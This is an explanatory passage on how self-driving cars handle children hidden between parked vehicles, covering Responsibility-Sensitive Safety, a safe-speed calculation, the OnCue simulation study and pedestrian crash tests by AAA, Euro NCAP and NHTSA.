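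Nyberg and colleagues prove that their method avoids collisions, but only if hidden road users obey the rules and the sensors correctly detect everything in their line of sight. The second condition is hard to meet. The Cruise car's camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software never tracked them. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation at a junction, where a vehicle can come out of only one or two places, whereas a child can step out between any two parked cars.

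**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, deals with hidden road users by limiting what the car must assume about them. The moment a hidden road user first becomes visible is the *exposure time*. From then on, the car must make a "proper response", usually braking. Before then, it must drive slowly enough for that response to prevent a collision with anyone moving at a reasonable speed. If someone darts out faster than the assumed limit, the car is not responsible under RSS.

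### The price of caution

The assumed speed of the hidden person has a large effect on how slowly the car must drive. Suppose a child steps out from a row of stopped vehicles and needs *t* seconds to reach the car's path. The car can stop if it is far enough away, and if it is very close, its front will have passed before the child gets there. At distances in between, the car can neither stop in time nor get past, like a driver who is too close to an amber light to stop and too far away to get through.

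This stretch disappears if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in *t* seconds at a steady speed:

0.3*v* + *v*²/16 ≤ *vt*, which gives *v* ≤ 16 × (*t* − 0.3)

The table shows this for a child walking at 5 km/h and one running at 9 km/h, at three distances between the side of the car and the stopped vehicles.

| Space beside the car | Top safe speed, child walking | Top safe speed, child running |
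|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 15 mph | 4 mph |
| 1.5 m | 28 mph | 11 mph |
| 2 m | 41 mph | 18 mph |

A car that leaves a metre of space has to pass every parked vehicle at no more than 4 mph to allow for running children. Few people would pay for a taxi that slow. Moving one metre further out raises the limit to 18 mph, so where there is room, changing position in the lane delays the car much less than slowing down. These speeds don't account for the chance that a child who arrives late runs into the side of the car.

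The alternative is to slow down only where hidden people are likely, based on cues such as a school, the time of day or an open car door. NHTSA is asking about this kind of judgement, which is harder to turn into a formula.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution in simulation. Hidden hazards are rare in recorded traffic. The researchers replayed 33,648 recordings from Waymo's public data and found only three conflicts of the kind they needed. Their program therefore adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to the recorded scene and controls when it comes into view and when it would reach the car. Another program tries up to 1,316 manoeuvres to check whether the car could have avoided a collision.

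They call an encounter *reactive* if at least one manoeuvre can prevent the collision after the hazard appears, and *anticipatory* if a manoeuvre works only when the car can see the hazard earlier. With braking alone, the Santa Monica collision would be anticipatory at 17 mph and reactive at 15 mph, so it is hard to say whether it was "avoidable" without first settling how fast the car should have been going.

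A simple rule-based planner hit the hidden pedestrian in 28.8% of the simulated encounters. The same planner never hit the pedestrian when set to drive more slowly, and a version that allowed for possible road users in the hidden areas did so in 1.7% of encounters. For pedestrians, driving slower therefore worked at least as well as allowing for hidden road users.

In encounters with cyclists, the collision rate of a planner that compares several candidate paths fell from 59.1% to 5.5% as the time between the cyclist coming into view and contact grew. The collision rate of a planner based on a neural network rose instead. After the researchers trained that network on examples of safe manoeuvres, its collision rate in reactive encounters dropped by 54.8 percentage points.

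The training also slowed the car when there was nothing to avoid. With the hazard removed, it covered 12.7 m less in eight seconds, making it about 5.7 km/h slower on average. If a taxi were that much slower throughout a 5 km trip that normally averages 30 km/h, the trip would take just over 12 minutes instead of 10.

### Tests with a child between parked cars

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking face the same scenario on test tracks. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four saloon cars with pedestrian detection, using a child-sized dummy that darted out from between two parked cars. At 20 mph, the cars hit the dummy in 89% of the runs.

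Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, had added a similar test in 2016. The dummy crosses at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles as the car approaches at up to 60 km/h. If the parked vehicles are a metre from the side of the test car, the dummy takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path. At 60 km/h the car covers 23.4 m in that time and needs 22.4 m to stop, on the same assumptions as before. A delay of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3 would cause a collision, so the fastest runs are a severe test of the software's reaction time.

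In 2024, the US regulator NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on most new cars and light trucks. As issued, the rule applies from September 2029. In one of its tests, a child dummy emerges from behind parked vehicles as a car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h, and the car must not touch the dummy.

These tests set the approach speed in advance, so they measure how well a car reacts but not whether it slows down before the child appears. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human has the same limitation. To test caution, testers have to let the car choose its own speed past the parked vehicles, with a child behind them on some runs but not others, as Ma and colleagues did with planners in simulation.
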